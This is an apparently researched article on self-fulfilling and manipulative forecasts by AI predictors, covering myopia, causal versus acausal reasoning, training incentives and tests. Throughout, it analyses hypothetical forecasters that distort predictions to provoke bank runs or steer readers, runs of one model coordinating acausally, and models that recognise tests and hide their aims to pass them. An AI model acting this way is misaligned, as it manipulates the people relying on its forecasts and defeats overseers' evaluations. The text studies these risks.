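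*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar possibility for language models. A model that maximised its long-run accuracy might continue a text badly at some points to make later predictions easier. Hudson and Treutlein point out that asking for a no-influence forecast doesn't remove this incentive, because the forecaster could distort that forecast to get easier questions.

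Hudson and Treutlein also consider a forecaster that is myopic except when two forecasts tie. In the bank-run example, the fixed points at 10 and 90 per cent have the same expected score, so such a forecaster could choose the one where the bank probably fails if that made its later questions easier. They think training is unlikely to produce a forecaster like this.

### Foresight and hindsight

A forecaster might also distort a later forecast to improve the score of an earlier one. Suppose that on Monday the AI correctly puts the chance of a bank run by Friday at 90 per cent. On Tuesday the bank finds a lender, and the chance falls to 50 per cent. On Wednesday the newspaper asks the AI how likely it is that the bank broke lending rules last year. If the AI overstates this probability by 20 points, it will frighten depositors and raise the chance of a run to 70 per cent.

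The overstatement lowers the AI's expected score on Wednesday's question by 0.08 but raises the expected score of Monday's forecast from 0.18 to 0.50, a net gain of 0.24. Whether the AI makes this trade depends on when it judges accuracy. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish a forecaster that aims for the best expected accuracy at the time of each forecast from one that aims to have been accurate once the outcome is known. The first has no reason to distort Wednesday's forecast, because Monday's was already as good as it could be when it was made. The second does better by helping to cause the run. Both policies fit historical data equally well, because a model can't affect outcomes that have already happened.

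Making a forecaster care only about a short period, instead of only about one forecast, would not clearly help. If the forecaster cares how its unresolved forecasts look at the end of the period, it can make them look better immediately by influencing what people expect. If it counts only forecasts that resolve within the period, it has no reason to be accurate about anything further ahead. Hudson and Treutlein were not optimistic about this approach.

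### What a forecast implies about other runs

Myopia prevents these sacrifices only if the forecaster judges each output solely by what that output causes. Philosophers disagree about whether decisions should be judged this way. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If you play against an exact copy of yourself in another room, your choice can't affect what the copy does, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. But the copy will almost certainly choose as you do, so your cooperating is strong evidence that it will cooperate too. Evidential decision theory takes this evidence into account and recommends cooperating.

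A causal forecaster counts only what its own output causes, while an acausal forecaster also counts what its output implies about copies, later runs of itself and similar models. This distinction matters more for AI systems, since two of them may run the same model, though Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that people have often regarded it as a philosophical curiosity.

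Suppose a new run of the same model answers each of the newspaper's questions, and each run tries to maximize only its own forecast's score. As in the Wednesday example, each run can give up 0.08 of its own score to add 0.32 to the score of the run before it. A causal run gains nothing by helping, so it reports honestly. An acausal run takes into account that the next run will face the same choice and make it by the same reasoning. If the next run's probability of helping is higher by *s* when this run helps, this run expects to gain 0.32*s* from helping. That is more than the 0.08 it gives up whenever *s* is above 0.25. The runs can therefore act together like a single forecaster that accepts a lower score on one forecast to raise the score of another, even though each run is myopic.

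*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 now but reduces its reward by 10 in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. But if the agent assumes that its predecessor made the same choice, pressing leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9, and refraining leaves it with 0. If the penalty instead falls on every run after the thousandth, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being in one of those later runs also has a selfish reason to refrain.

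Hudson and Treutlein expect causal forecasters to be more prone to obvious self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments, and acausal forecasters to be more prone to subtle manipulation over long periods. They hope training will produce causal forecasters by default, but historical data can't confirm that it has, because a capable acausal forecaster would give the same answers as a causal one on every past case.

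### The objection that forecasters are myopic by default

A reader commented on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that oracles would obviously be myopic by default, and asked why the discussion did not assume this. The response was that myopia was more likely than not under historical training, but that "there is no gradient pushing towards it" and no way to guarantee it or test for it. Myopia would also not be enough, according to the reply, because a myopic forecaster with an acausal decision theory could still influence the world over time.

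Sacrificing one prediction for others never improves the score on historical data, so gradient descent creates no pressure to learn it. But a model that would make sacrifices only when they improve its overall score makes none on these data, so training creates no pressure to remove the tendency either. Models with and without the tendency can fit the data equally well, so the reader's objection is a claim about which kind training tends to find.

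Hubinger and colleagues give some support to both sides. Training a language model to predict the next word doesn't directly reward long-term aims, so the model would need an extra step to acquire them. But to predict human writing well, it must be able to model people who plan far ahead, and later training might put that ability to other uses.

### Tests of myopia

No published test settles whether a forecaster trained on past records is myopic. The clearest experiments test learning algorithms in small artificial environments. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both have an average of zero, so zero is the best prediction for each taken separately. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other is exactly zero in the next round and therefore easy to predict. Predicting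 just over 0.5 instead of zero raises the expected squared error in the current round by a little over 0.25.

Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made this sacrifice. Sacrifices often appeared when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still adjusted only to its present errors, but the selection favoured learners that had made their own future predictions easier. The sacrifices largely disappeared when the researchers rotated learners among environments, so that the benefit of each sacrifice went to a different learner.

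The environment in this test responded to predictions. Outcomes in a historical archive are already fixed, so a developer who compares models on archived cases cannot reward such sacrifices. A developer who keeps whichever model performs best in use might reward them unintentionally.

In a second test, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained the program with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, and set the algorithm to ignore future rewards. The program should have learned to defect, but in three of five runs it cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

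This happened because the program usually repeated its last move. Most of its experience of cooperating came after it had cooperated, when the reward was 0, and most of its experience of defecting came after it had defected, when the reward was −0.5. Cooperating could therefore look as good as defecting, even though defecting would have earned 0.5 more at any given moment. The program behaved like an acausal agent only because it treated a correlation as an effect.

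Murphy and Kinniment tried to test language models directly. In more than 1,000 prompts, they asked a model to choose with equal probability between two answers, labelled with neutral letters such as A and B. One answer was harmless and the other was false or offensive. Three of four models from OpenAI's InstructGPT series, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions, clearly favoured the letter of the harmless answer, but the original GPT-3 models did not.

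Murphy and Kinniment realised that this result, which at first looked like non-myopia, had two possible explanations. The models may have avoided a letter because it would commit them to offensive words later, or they may have been myopic and learned to avoid any letter printed next to offensive text. Murphy and Kinniment planned a follow-up to compare prompts that require the model to repeat the chosen answer with prompts that require only the letter. One commenter also questioned their definition. If the text is fixed and the scoring rule is proper, the best prediction of each next word is also the best choice for the whole passage, so the model gains nothing by sacrificing one prediction.

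*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) tested a narrower kind of sacrifice, in which a language model uses some of its computation for one word to store information that helps predict later ones. The study compared an ordinary GPT-2 model with a myopic version, in which the computation for each word served only the next prediction. The cross-entropy loss was 3.28 for the ordinary model and 3.40 for the myopic one, so preparing for later words helped slightly. In a third version, a separate model supplied the stored information, so the main model could use its computation just to predict the next word. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later words added at most about 0.02 to the ordinary model's loss on the current prediction. This is evidence against a large sacrifice in how the model uses its computation, but it is little evidence about a model whose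 predictions could change later text.

There is more evidence about acausal reasoning. Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent but never at 100. In many of their written explanations, the models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Some models responded to the score even when it was based on random noise. The results show that many current models can reason acausally when a prompt draws attention to similarity, but not that they would do so when making forecasts.

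Hubinger and colleagues propose a test closer to forecasting. Experimenters tell a model that they will run whichever experiment it predicts, then ask it to predict the next experiment and its result. If the model tended to predict simple experiments, that would suggest it was making its own task easier. Hubinger and colleagues warn that no test of behaviour can rule out a model that hides its aims.

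Krueger, in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs*, suggests fine-tuning a language model to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, rewarding it only for the present round. He would treat persistent cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But the model might cooperate only because it is imitating far-sighted people in its training text. A dangerous model might also recognise the test, which its training data probably describe, and defect to pass.

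## Which of these policies is training likely to produce?

Every policy in the bank-run table fits past records equally well, so the policy a trained model follows also depends on the training algorithm, which computations a network learns most easily, and what else the model knows. Researchers agree that the model's own forecasts had no effect on its training data, but they disagree about what this implies.

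In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) compared proposed designs for safe AI by diagramming what each system decides, what earns it a reward, and what causes what. In the diagram for supervised learning, no arrow runs from the system's answer to the correct label. They write that once deployed, such a system keeps acting "as if its answer does not affect the label", whether or not it does. They draw a different diagram for a stock-price service whose labels come from the market after people have traded on its predictions. That system has an incentive to predict that a company's shares will soon be worthless, because a trusted prediction could bankrupt the company and so come true.

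Hubinger and colleagues regard how a model will generalise in the same situation as an open question. The training data contain no case in which a model did better by allowing for its own influence, so training does not reward it for doing so. Training does not penalise it either, because the data also contain no case in which its forecast should have changed the outcome but did not.

Neither position holds that training on historical data rewards influence. Their disagreement is about what the model learns from outcomes that its predictions could not affect. It might learn that its predictions never affect outcomes, or only that they did not affect the outcomes in the archive. Everitt and colleagues assume that a system carries the causal structure of its training into use. They acknowledge that a deployed model with fixed parameters receives no reward, so its goal is "a kind of fiction",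 but they defend the fiction as a good way to predict behaviour. Their assumption is a reasonable modelling choice, but it presupposes an answer to the question of what the model learns, which Hubinger and colleagues leave open.

### What gradient descent gives credit for

The best argument for expecting harmless behaviour comes from the mathematics of training. Suppose that a forecaster raises its forecast *p* slightly. Under the quadratic rule, its expected score changes at the rate

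4[*f*(*p*) − *p*] + *f*′(*p*) × (4*p* − 2)

The first term rewards the forecaster for moving towards the event's actual probability. The second rewards it for changing that probability, and 4*p* − 2 is the difference between its score if the event happens and its score if it does not. In historical training *f* is flat, so *f*′(*p*) is zero and only the first term remains, which pulls the forecast towards the baseline.

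Ordinary gradient descent would leave out the second term even if outcomes responded to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that the algorithm treats the observed outcome as fixed and computes how a slightly different forecast would have scored on it. In the bank-run example, the first term is zero at the fixed point of 90 per cent, while the second is 0.64 × 1.6, or about 1.02, so a score maximiser gains about 0.01 by raising its forecast one percentage point. Gradient descent does not account for that gain, so it leaves the forecast at 90 per cent.

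Other algorithms, such as the policy-gradient methods common in reinforcement learning, do account for a forecast's effect on the outcome. They try varied outputs and reinforce those followed by high scores. If a forecaster's outputs affect the outcomes on which it is scored, these methods push it towards the forecast that maximises its score, including through that effect. Protection against this therefore comes from the training method as well as the data.

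This argument shows that training on past data never rewards a forecaster for influencing events. But training might not remove a tendency to influence them if it arose as a by-product of something useful, since the tendency would cause no errors on past cases. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly caution about their own analysis that, even when training sets the right incentives, the learned model may pursue a different objective on new predictions.

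### Is honesty the simpler policy?

When two procedures fit the data equally well, training may still favour the simpler one. Hudson and Treutlein think this gives truthful reporting an advantage over score maximisation. A truthful forecaster estimates the event's probability and reports it. A maximiser has to make the same estimate and then work out which report would score best. If it compared every whole percentage from 0 to 100, it would evaluate 101 candidates for each archived bank and then choose its original estimate.

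This argument is partly convincing, but it assumes that a forecaster has to learn the extra calculation from scratch. A language model that predicts the words of chess players, generals and investors may already have some mechanisms for comparing actions by their results. Applying them to its own forecasts could then take little extra learning. The calculation would still be unnecessary on historical data, but it would add less complexity than the count of 101 candidates suggests.

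The argument also gives no reason to expect one of the two honest-looking policies, the no-influence forecast and the fixed point, over the other. For a small credit-scoring model, the no-influence forecast is surely simpler, because the model represents an applicant's income and debts but not a bank reading its output. For a model that knows a great deal about newspapers and depositors, ignoring the published forecast might take an additional step. Hudson and Treutlein point out that it would be hard to keep such a model from realising that it exists, since it could infer this from the simple fact that machines can make predictions. They think a forecaster that accounts for none of its effects is unlikely to arise by default.

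### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Much of the early argument about self-knowledge concerned the fictional prediction machine in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. An intern at the machine's company worries that some questions have several self-fulfilling answers and that the machine must somehow choose among them. A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm only moves each output towards what was observed, so the machine need not reach a self-fulfilling answer and its outputs could cycle instead.

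John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would by default have no sense of itself. Its model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but it would treat that object like any other. He suspected that the machine would need special code to connect that object to the calculation it was running. He offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain clearly how such a machine might go wrong.

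Evan Hubinger answered in the comments that a preference for simplicity favors the opposite outcome. If the data tell a model enough about itself that it has to form a self-model, it stores two copies of the information about how it makes predictions, one in the machinery that makes them and one in its picture of the world. A model that used a single copy would be simpler. John_Maxwell objected that training data are rarely about the model being trained, and compared the argument to expecting a compression program to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger replied that the relevant length is the model's, not the data set's, and that in a network such as GPT-2, training produces nearly all the prediction machinery. They did not reach agreement.

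Hubinger's argument depends on the data containing enough information about the model to make a self-model worthwhile. Loan records do not meet this condition, but a large collection of text that discusses language models plausibly does. The argument is therefore stronger for the systems that people now consult about world events than for most of the forecasting models that banks and hospitals use. Even for language models, the argument concerns only what information the model has about itself, and a model that can identify the printed forecast as its own could use that information to report truthfully.

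John_Maxwell also argued that the AI could not take its forecast into account while computing it, because that "would require time travel". Demski replied that it might still guess its own output quite well. An AI that has forecast about 12 per cent for a certain bank all month can predict that today's forecast will be similar. Putting 12 per cent into the bank's response function gives 10.9 per cent, so a rough guess is enough to move the forecast away from the baseline and towards a fixed point.

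The commenter Lukas Finnveden expected a model to end up making self-fulfilling forecasts if its developers trained it on outcomes it could affect. But he agreed that a model trained only on data it could not affect, and then frozen, "probably won't exhibit this kind of behaviour", because training would not select for it. This reason doesn't rule out the behaviour appearing without selection.

### Learning about influence from other forecasters

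Training on past data excludes only the effects of the model's own forecasts, so the data may still contain many effects of other people's forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues expect language models' training data to include predictions by earlier models, as well as people reasoning about how their own predictions will change events. For example, a bank regulator might explain in print why she never comments on a weak bank. To predict what she writes next, a model has to follow her reasoning.

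For example, suppose an archive covers banks like the one in the earlier example, and each record includes any forecast a newspaper printed. Among banks with no printed forecast, 20 per cent suffered a run. Where a newspaper printed a 20 per cent chance of a run, 15.8 per cent of banks suffered one, and where it printed a 90 per cent chance, 90 per cent did. A model that fits these records has learned part of the response function without having influenced anything.

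When the model is later asked about a new bank, the field for the printed forecast is empty, because the model is now computing the number that belongs there. It could read the empty field as "no forecast" and report 20 per cent. It could fill in a typical newspaper forecast of 20 per cent and report 15.8. Or it could fill in its own provisional answer, recalculate, and repeat until the answer stops changing. Starting from 20, it would then report 10. All three procedures give the same answers for every bank in the archive, because the field there is never ambiguous.

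Hubinger and colleagues note that if an earlier version of the same model wrote some of the printed forecasts, the records come close to showing the new model's own influence. Even without such records, a sufficiently capable model could work out from ordinary histories of banking that a trusted forecast of a bank run can cause one.

All this gives us reason not to assume that a capable model believes its forecasts have no effect. It is much weaker evidence that the model will exploit the effect. A model could understand the effect without trying to use it, just as a person can predict what an alarming headline would do without wanting to print one.

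### How a truthful forecaster reaches a fixed point

A forecaster can produce self-fulfilling predictions without any preference for them. In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues consider a model that has learned from historical data to report its beliefs, and that does not consider the report's effects when choosing it. If its understanding of the world still generalises correctly to published forecasts, report and belief respond to each other as in the two-player game described earlier, so the model can settle only at a fixed point.

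The argument holds only if the report follows the belief, the belief responds to the report, and the adjustments settle. If the belief does not respond, the result is a no-influence forecast. If the adjustments never settle, as with the intensive care patients, the forecast depends on when the calculation stops. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated adjustment settles at a nearby fixed point if the response function's slope there is between −1 and 1. For the bank, the slope is 0.4 at the fixed point of 10 per cent and 0.64 at 90 per cent, but 1.225 at the unstable fixed point of 60 per cent.

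Even a forecaster that tries to maximise its score may end up at a fixed point. This happens if it uses causal decision theory and believes that its report doesn't affect the event's probability, although the two are correlated. It then treats the probability as given when it compares reports. After learning which report it had chosen, it would still choose that report only if the report was a fixed point.

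Which fixed point a truthful forecaster reaches depends on its starting guess and its search method. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent chance of a run. Substituting each answer back into the response function gives 47.6 per cent, then lower figures that approach 10. If it instead solves *f*(*p*) = *p* with Newton's method, which follows the slope of a curve to where it would cross zero, it reaches 60 per cent in a single step from the same start. Two truthful forecasters with identical beliefs about depositors could therefore publish very different numbers because they used different search methods.

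A real model may also stop before it reaches any fixed point. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might follow the chain of predictions about predictions for only a limited number of steps, or begin from an assumed distribution over its own outputs. If a model starts from the bank's baseline of 20 per cent and makes two corrections, it reports 12.9 per cent. Once the newspaper prints that figure, the chance of a run is 11.3 per cent. This forecast is honest and nearly right, but its accuracy depends on a starting assumption that nobody chose.

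Readers' reactions also narrow the choice. People who see a forecast that their plan will end badly for them can change the plan, which makes the forecast wrong. Hudson and Treutlein infer that fixed points will tend to look good to their readers. A bank run is an exception. Depositors as a group would be better off if everyone left their money in the bank, but each of them is safer withdrawing once a run seems likely, so the forecast of 90 per cent fulfils itself although everyone dislikes the result. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about a predicted fall in share prices. They add that people are poor judges of whether a distant and unfamiliar future is good, so a forecast that looks good to its readers offers limited reassurance.

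### Four routes to a forecaster that seeks influence

Hudson lists four ways a forecaster could come to seek influence even if gradient descent does not reward it. The table covers whether each could operate when the model could not have influenced any outcome in its training data.

| Route | Can it operate under purely historical training? |
|---|---|
| The model searches over possible forecasts and chooses by expected score | Yes, if developers build in such a search or the model learns one for another purpose |
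| Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as population-based training or economic competition | Not while the selection uses archived cases, but it can once people choose models by their results in use |
| A model trained on historical data generalises to settings where it has influence | Yes, this can happen to any historically trained model once people act on its forecasts |
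| Developers produce powerful models by a process that isn't based on gradients | Possibly: the new process would see the same uninfluenced scores, but might settle on a different policy among those that fit |

Search and generalisation are the most important routes here, and they work together. Search provides a way to find the score-maximising forecast, and generalisation determines whether the model applies it to its own effects. An explicit search also weakens the two arguments for harmless behaviour, which are that gradient descent gave no credit for influence and that truthful reporting was simpler to learn. If a developer adds a program that uses a trained model to evaluate many candidate forecasts and prints the one with the highest expected score, neither argument applies, because the program maximises the score by construction. Whether it exploits its influence depends on whether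 the model's evaluation of each candidate accounts for people reading it.

### What the forecaster would have to recognise

To depart from the no-influence forecast, a model has to connect the number it is computing with the number that people will read. The newspaper's AI would have to recognise the printed forecast as its own output, or at least as one that will match it. It would also have to recognise that the bank is a current case, not one from the archive, and use what it knows about depositors even though the question mentions only the bank's balance sheet. If any of these steps fails, a model that can explain bank runs may still report 20 per cent.

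Distinguishing live cases from archived ones may be hard for a model. A language model does not learn from text in strict chronological order, so, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, it has to infer when a passage was written. They consider it unclear whether a model trained only on past text will generalise to later dates. The model could treat a question about next Friday as a live request or as part of an old article. In the second case, it would have no reason to expect its answer to affect anything.

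Evidence that models have these abilities would make the no-influence forecast less likely. It would not show that they maximise their scores, because a truthful forecaster needs the same abilities to reach a fixed point. How experimenters measure the abilities also matters, because a model that can pick out its own writing when asked may not do so while making a forecast. The prisoner's dilemma experiments by Kundu and colleagues have this limitation, since their prompts pointed out the similarity.

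If a model realises that the readers in a test are imaginary, an honest calculation gives it the baseline, because its forecast cannot cause a bank run. Testers would then learn nothing from its answer about the forecast it would publish in a newspaper.

### An experiment that would distinguish the policies

Hudson ran a toy experiment that comes close to testing these arguments about what training should produce. He trained small networks to predict which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight possible actions. A simulated decision-maker read the predictions and was more likely to take an action if its predicted outcome was better. Hudson let the training signal pass through the decision-maker's choice, so the networks received credit for influencing it. They learned to steer the decision-maker towards actions whose outcomes were easy to predict. Their accuracy across all eight actions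 rose early in training, then fell sharply.

Hudson then took networks that had learned this behaviour and blocked the part of the signal that ran through the choice, which he describes as similar to training only on historical data. The networks became less manipulative, although another method reduced the behaviour faster and further. In a separate check, training the networks on historical data first did not substantially change his results. This suggests that the earlier training gave little lasting protection against manipulation once the networks began to receive credit for influence.

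These results support the view that the training signal matters, at least in small networks. But Hudson first rewarded the networks for influence and then measured how well they unlearned it. A model trained on historical data has never been rewarded for influence, and the question is which policy it has learned, as shown by its forecasts once it begins to influence events.

Researchers could test this by training models from scratch on an invented world in which nobody ever acted on a forecast. They would then freeze the models and present new cases, stating that people will read the forecast and how they will react. The policies should give clearly different numbers for these cases. In the table, the first response function is new and has an assumed baseline of 40 per cent. The second is the road from the earlier example, with its baseline of 80 per cent.

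| Policy | Forecast when *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p* | Forecast when *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p* |
|---|---|---|
| No-influence forecast | 40% | 80% |
| Forecast of the world in which the baseline was printed | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed point | 60% | 60% |
| Logarithmic-score maximiser | 82% | 58% |

The maximiser forecasts above the fixed point in one case and below it in the other. On the road, a lower forecast attracts drivers and makes a jam more likely, so the outcome becomes slightly easier to predict. A model that merely tended to exaggerate would forecast above 60 per cent in both cases.

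The researchers would also need to ask each model what would happen if someone else's forecast of 40, 60 or 82 per cent were printed. A model that answers wrongly may report the baseline because it can't predict the effect of a printed forecast. If it answers correctly and still reports the baseline, it has learned to leave the effect of its own forecast out of its prediction. The researchers could also tell the model in some cases that its forecast will stay sealed, and check that it gives the baseline, as every policy should in that case.

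Many policies fit the archive, so the researchers would have to repeat the training from different random starting parameters and count how often each policy appeared. They could then add other forecasters' published predictions to the archive, or give the models more time to search, and see whether the counts changed. If models that understood the readers' reactions kept reporting 40 per cent in the first case, that would support Everitt and colleagues. Reports near 60 per cent would fit the argument about truthful forecasters, and reports near 82 per cent would show that a model can learn to exploit its influence after training only on data it did not influence.

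## Can the error after deployment be predicted from historical data alone?

Predicting the error after deployment requires knowledge from outside the historical data. Once a forecaster publishes *p*, its error is *p* − *f*(*p*), where *f*(*p*) is the chance of the event after publication. Historical records give only the baseline, which is compatible with any response function *f*. If a bank's baseline chance of a run is 20 per cent, the chance after the newspaper prints "20 per cent" might be 15.8 per cent or 60 per cent.

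A little knowledge beyond the historical data can be enough to bound the error. If regulators are sure that no forecast can move the chance of a run more than 5 percentage points from its baseline, the no-influence forecast is wrong by at most 5 points. Knowing only that *f* is smooth would not be enough, because forecasts of 20 and 21 per cent may have almost the same effect even if publishing either has a large effect compared with publishing nothing.

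### Archives that include earlier forecasts

Many organisations were already using a forecaster when they collected their data. For example, a lender's records may come from years when an older model set the interest rates. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* examines when such records can be used to learn how forecasts affect outcomes. The goal is to learn the average outcome for every combination of a person's features and a forecast, which amounts to a separate response function for each kind of person. These averages are identifiable if, given unlimited data of the same kind, only one answer would fit both the data and the analyst's assumptions. If they aren't identifiable, a bigger sample won't solve the problem.

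Ignoring the old forecasts has a cost that is easy to write down in a simple case. Suppose that raising the forecast by one unit raises the outcome by α units. A lender fits a model to outcomes recorded under the old forecasts, then replaces those forecasts with new ones. The model's mean squared error rises by

α² × (mean squared difference between the old and new forecasts)

If α is 0.5 and the forecasts differ by 0.2 for every applicant, the extra error is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. The lender could calculate this before deployment only if it knew α.

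Estimating α requires a record of the old forecasts, but that record may not be enough. For example, suppose an old forecaster rated each bank's weakness *x* from 0 to 1 and always printed *x* as the probability of a run, and that a share 0.9*x* of the banks rated *x* had runs. Weakness alone may have caused the runs, or weakness may have contributed 0.4*x* and the printed forecast *p* another 0.5*p*. Both explanations fit every record, because *p* always equalled *x*. If a new forecaster prints 30 per cent for a bank rated 0.6, the first explanation implies a 54 per cent chance of a run and the second implies 39 per cent.

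The same problem arises whenever the old forecast was a fixed function of the features and the analyst has no further assumptions to separate the two. The paper describes three conditions that can resolve it:

- **Random forecasts.** If the old forecaster added random noise before printing, equally weak banks received different forecasts, and comparing them reveals the effect. Some organisations already add such noise to protect privacy. If the noise has a limited range, the records cover only forecasts close to those the old model would have given.
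- **Forecasts more complex than the direct effect.** Suppose the old forecaster printed *x*², and the share of runs was 0.4*x* + 0.5*x*². An analyst who knows that weakness has a straight-line effect can attribute the curved part to the forecasts. But if the effect of weakness might itself be curved, the same records are compatible with forecasts that had no effect.
- **Rounded forecasts.** If the old forecaster printed only "low risk" or "high risk", with the cut-off at 0.5, banks rated 0.49 and 0.51 were nearly identical but received different forecasts. A jump in the share of runs at 0.5 measures the effect there. To apply that figure to much weaker or stronger banks, the analyst has to assume that the forecast adds the same amount everywhere.

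Deliberate randomisation is the most dependable of the three, but a lender would have to assign interest rates at random, which current regulation does not allow.

The researchers tested these conditions on US census income records, using 200,000 training cases and simulating the forecasts and their effects. When the old forecasts were a fixed linear function of the features, adding them as an input worsened predictions of outcomes under a new forecaster. The fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast, including the part that the features had caused. When the old forecasts were rounded, came from a more complex forecaster or included even a little noise, adding them reduced the error to that of a model trained under the new forecaster. The effects were simulated to meet the assumptions, so these results don't show how often real effects meet them. The researchers recommend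 small updates to a deployed model over large changes justified by extrapolation.

The method also assumes that a forecast about one person affects only that person. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that car navigation does not easily fit this assumption. A predicted jam on one road sends drivers onto others, so the outcome on each road depends on the forecasts for neighbouring roads. Similarly, a forecast of a run on one bank could alarm depositors at another. In practice, analysts can seldom apply the method, because public datasets rarely include the forecasts that were in use when the data were collected.

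### Testing for influence before deployment

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest looking for ways to detect whether predictions influence outcomes without identifying the whole mechanism. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes one for yes-or-no predictions. While collecting data, before training any model, the developer assigns each case a prediction by coin toss and then compares outcomes in the two groups. Comparing outcomes under existing predictions would not isolate their influence, because the groups already differ. For example, patients whom a doctor expects to die already differ from other patients.

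The number of cases needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Let *s* be the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and *d* the difference between them. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the estimated minimum for each group is

*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

If a prediction of "yes" raises the rate from 50 to 60 per cent, *N* is about 190, but if it raises the rate only to 51 per cent, *N* is about 19,200. At these minimum sizes, the test would find the effect only about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of finding it takes roughly twice as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the settings that a given number of cases can't resolve "regions of indistinguishability", and in their simulations some remained with 10,000 cases per group.

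The simple version of the test assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. If a prediction helped half the patients and harmed the other half equally, the groups would look alike and the test would miss the effect. The test also requires people to act on random predictions, which is hard to justify when the prediction is a diagnosis. Where the test is feasible, it is an experiment that supplies variation missing from historical records, so it does not show that those records alone are enough.

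### Learning when the response is known

The error after deployment is much easier to predict if the modeller already knows how people will respond. In classical learning theory, a set of classifiers, such as all straight-line rules, is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for any tolerance and any level of confidence short of certainty, some finite number of cases is enough to find a classifier whose accuracy is within that tolerance of the best in the set. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, train the classifier on historical data but measure its accuracy on the distribution that its own deployment produces.

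Most of their analysis uses a linear shift. Let *q* be the historical probability of a positive outcome for someone with given features. After deployment it becomes

*a*₁*q* + *a*₂ if the classifier predicts a positive outcome,

*a*₃*q* + *a*₄ if it predicts a negative one.

Predictions have no influence on outcomes when *a*₁ = *a*₃ = 1 and *a*₂ = *a*₄ = 0. Otherwise, the learner replaces the usual count of mistakes with a penalty for each historical case. The last column below gives the penalties for a placebo effect of strength 0.3, where "positive" means a patient's disease gets worse.

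| Prediction | Recorded outcome | Penalty | Placebo effect of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂ | 0 |
| Positive | Negative | 1 − *a*₂ | 0.7 |
| Negative | Positive | *a*₃ + *a*₄ | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | *a*₄ | 0 |

The average penalty is called the "performative empirical risk". Its expected value equals the classifier's error rate after deployment, so a modeller who knows the four constants can estimate that error from historical records alone. Kirev and colleagues prove that any set of classifiers that is PAC-learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable under a known linear shift.

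The result extends to known shifts that also change people's features, as long as no kind of case becomes more than a fixed number of times as common after deployment. This condition excludes outcomes that never occurred in the historical population. For example, if no bank of a certain type had ever suffered a run, reweighting the historical cases could not represent a world where forecasts cause such runs.

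Learnability guarantees only that the learner gets close to the best classifier in the set, which may still be poor when predictions make themselves less likely to come true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that predicting heavy traffic halves its probability, while predicting a clear road raises the probability of heavy traffic from *q* to 0.7*q* + 0.3. On a road where *q* is 0.6, a prediction of heavy traffic is wrong 70 per cent of the time, and a prediction of a clear road is wrong 72 per cent of the time. More data would help the learner find that predicting heavy traffic is the better option, but would not lower its error rate.

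### The accurate but harmful diagnosis

In the placebo example, a pessimistic diagnosis makes a patient more likely to decline, for instance through stress, and an optimistic one has no effect. At strength 0.3, the pessimistic diagnosis raises the chance of decline from *q* to 0.7*q* + 0.3. It is then wrong with probability 0.7(1 − *q*), while the optimistic diagnosis is wrong with probability *q*. The two error probabilities are equal when *q* = 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. The most accurate classifier therefore predicts decline when *q* is above about 0.41, instead of above 0.5.

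Among 1,000 patients whose historical chance of decline is 45 per cent, about 450 decline if the classifier predicts recovery, so about 550 predictions are correct. If it predicts decline, about 615 patients decline, so about 615 predictions are correct. Predicting decline therefore produces 65 more correct predictions, but 165 more patients get worse. It is correct more often because doctors tell these patients that they will decline, which makes decline more likely.

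An ordinary classifier also does harm here, since it predicts decline for everyone whose risk is above 50 per cent and so raises that risk. But it does not extend this prediction to more patients in order to be right more often. The lower threshold is a yes-or-no version of the score-maximising forecast, and the learner uses it because its developers wrote the placebo effect into the loss function. Ordinary training on the same records would penalise both kinds of mistake equally and keep the threshold at 0.5. The theorem shows that a learner can find the score-maximising policy without seeing any influenced outcomes, but it gives no reason to expect that policy when the loss function leaves out the influence.

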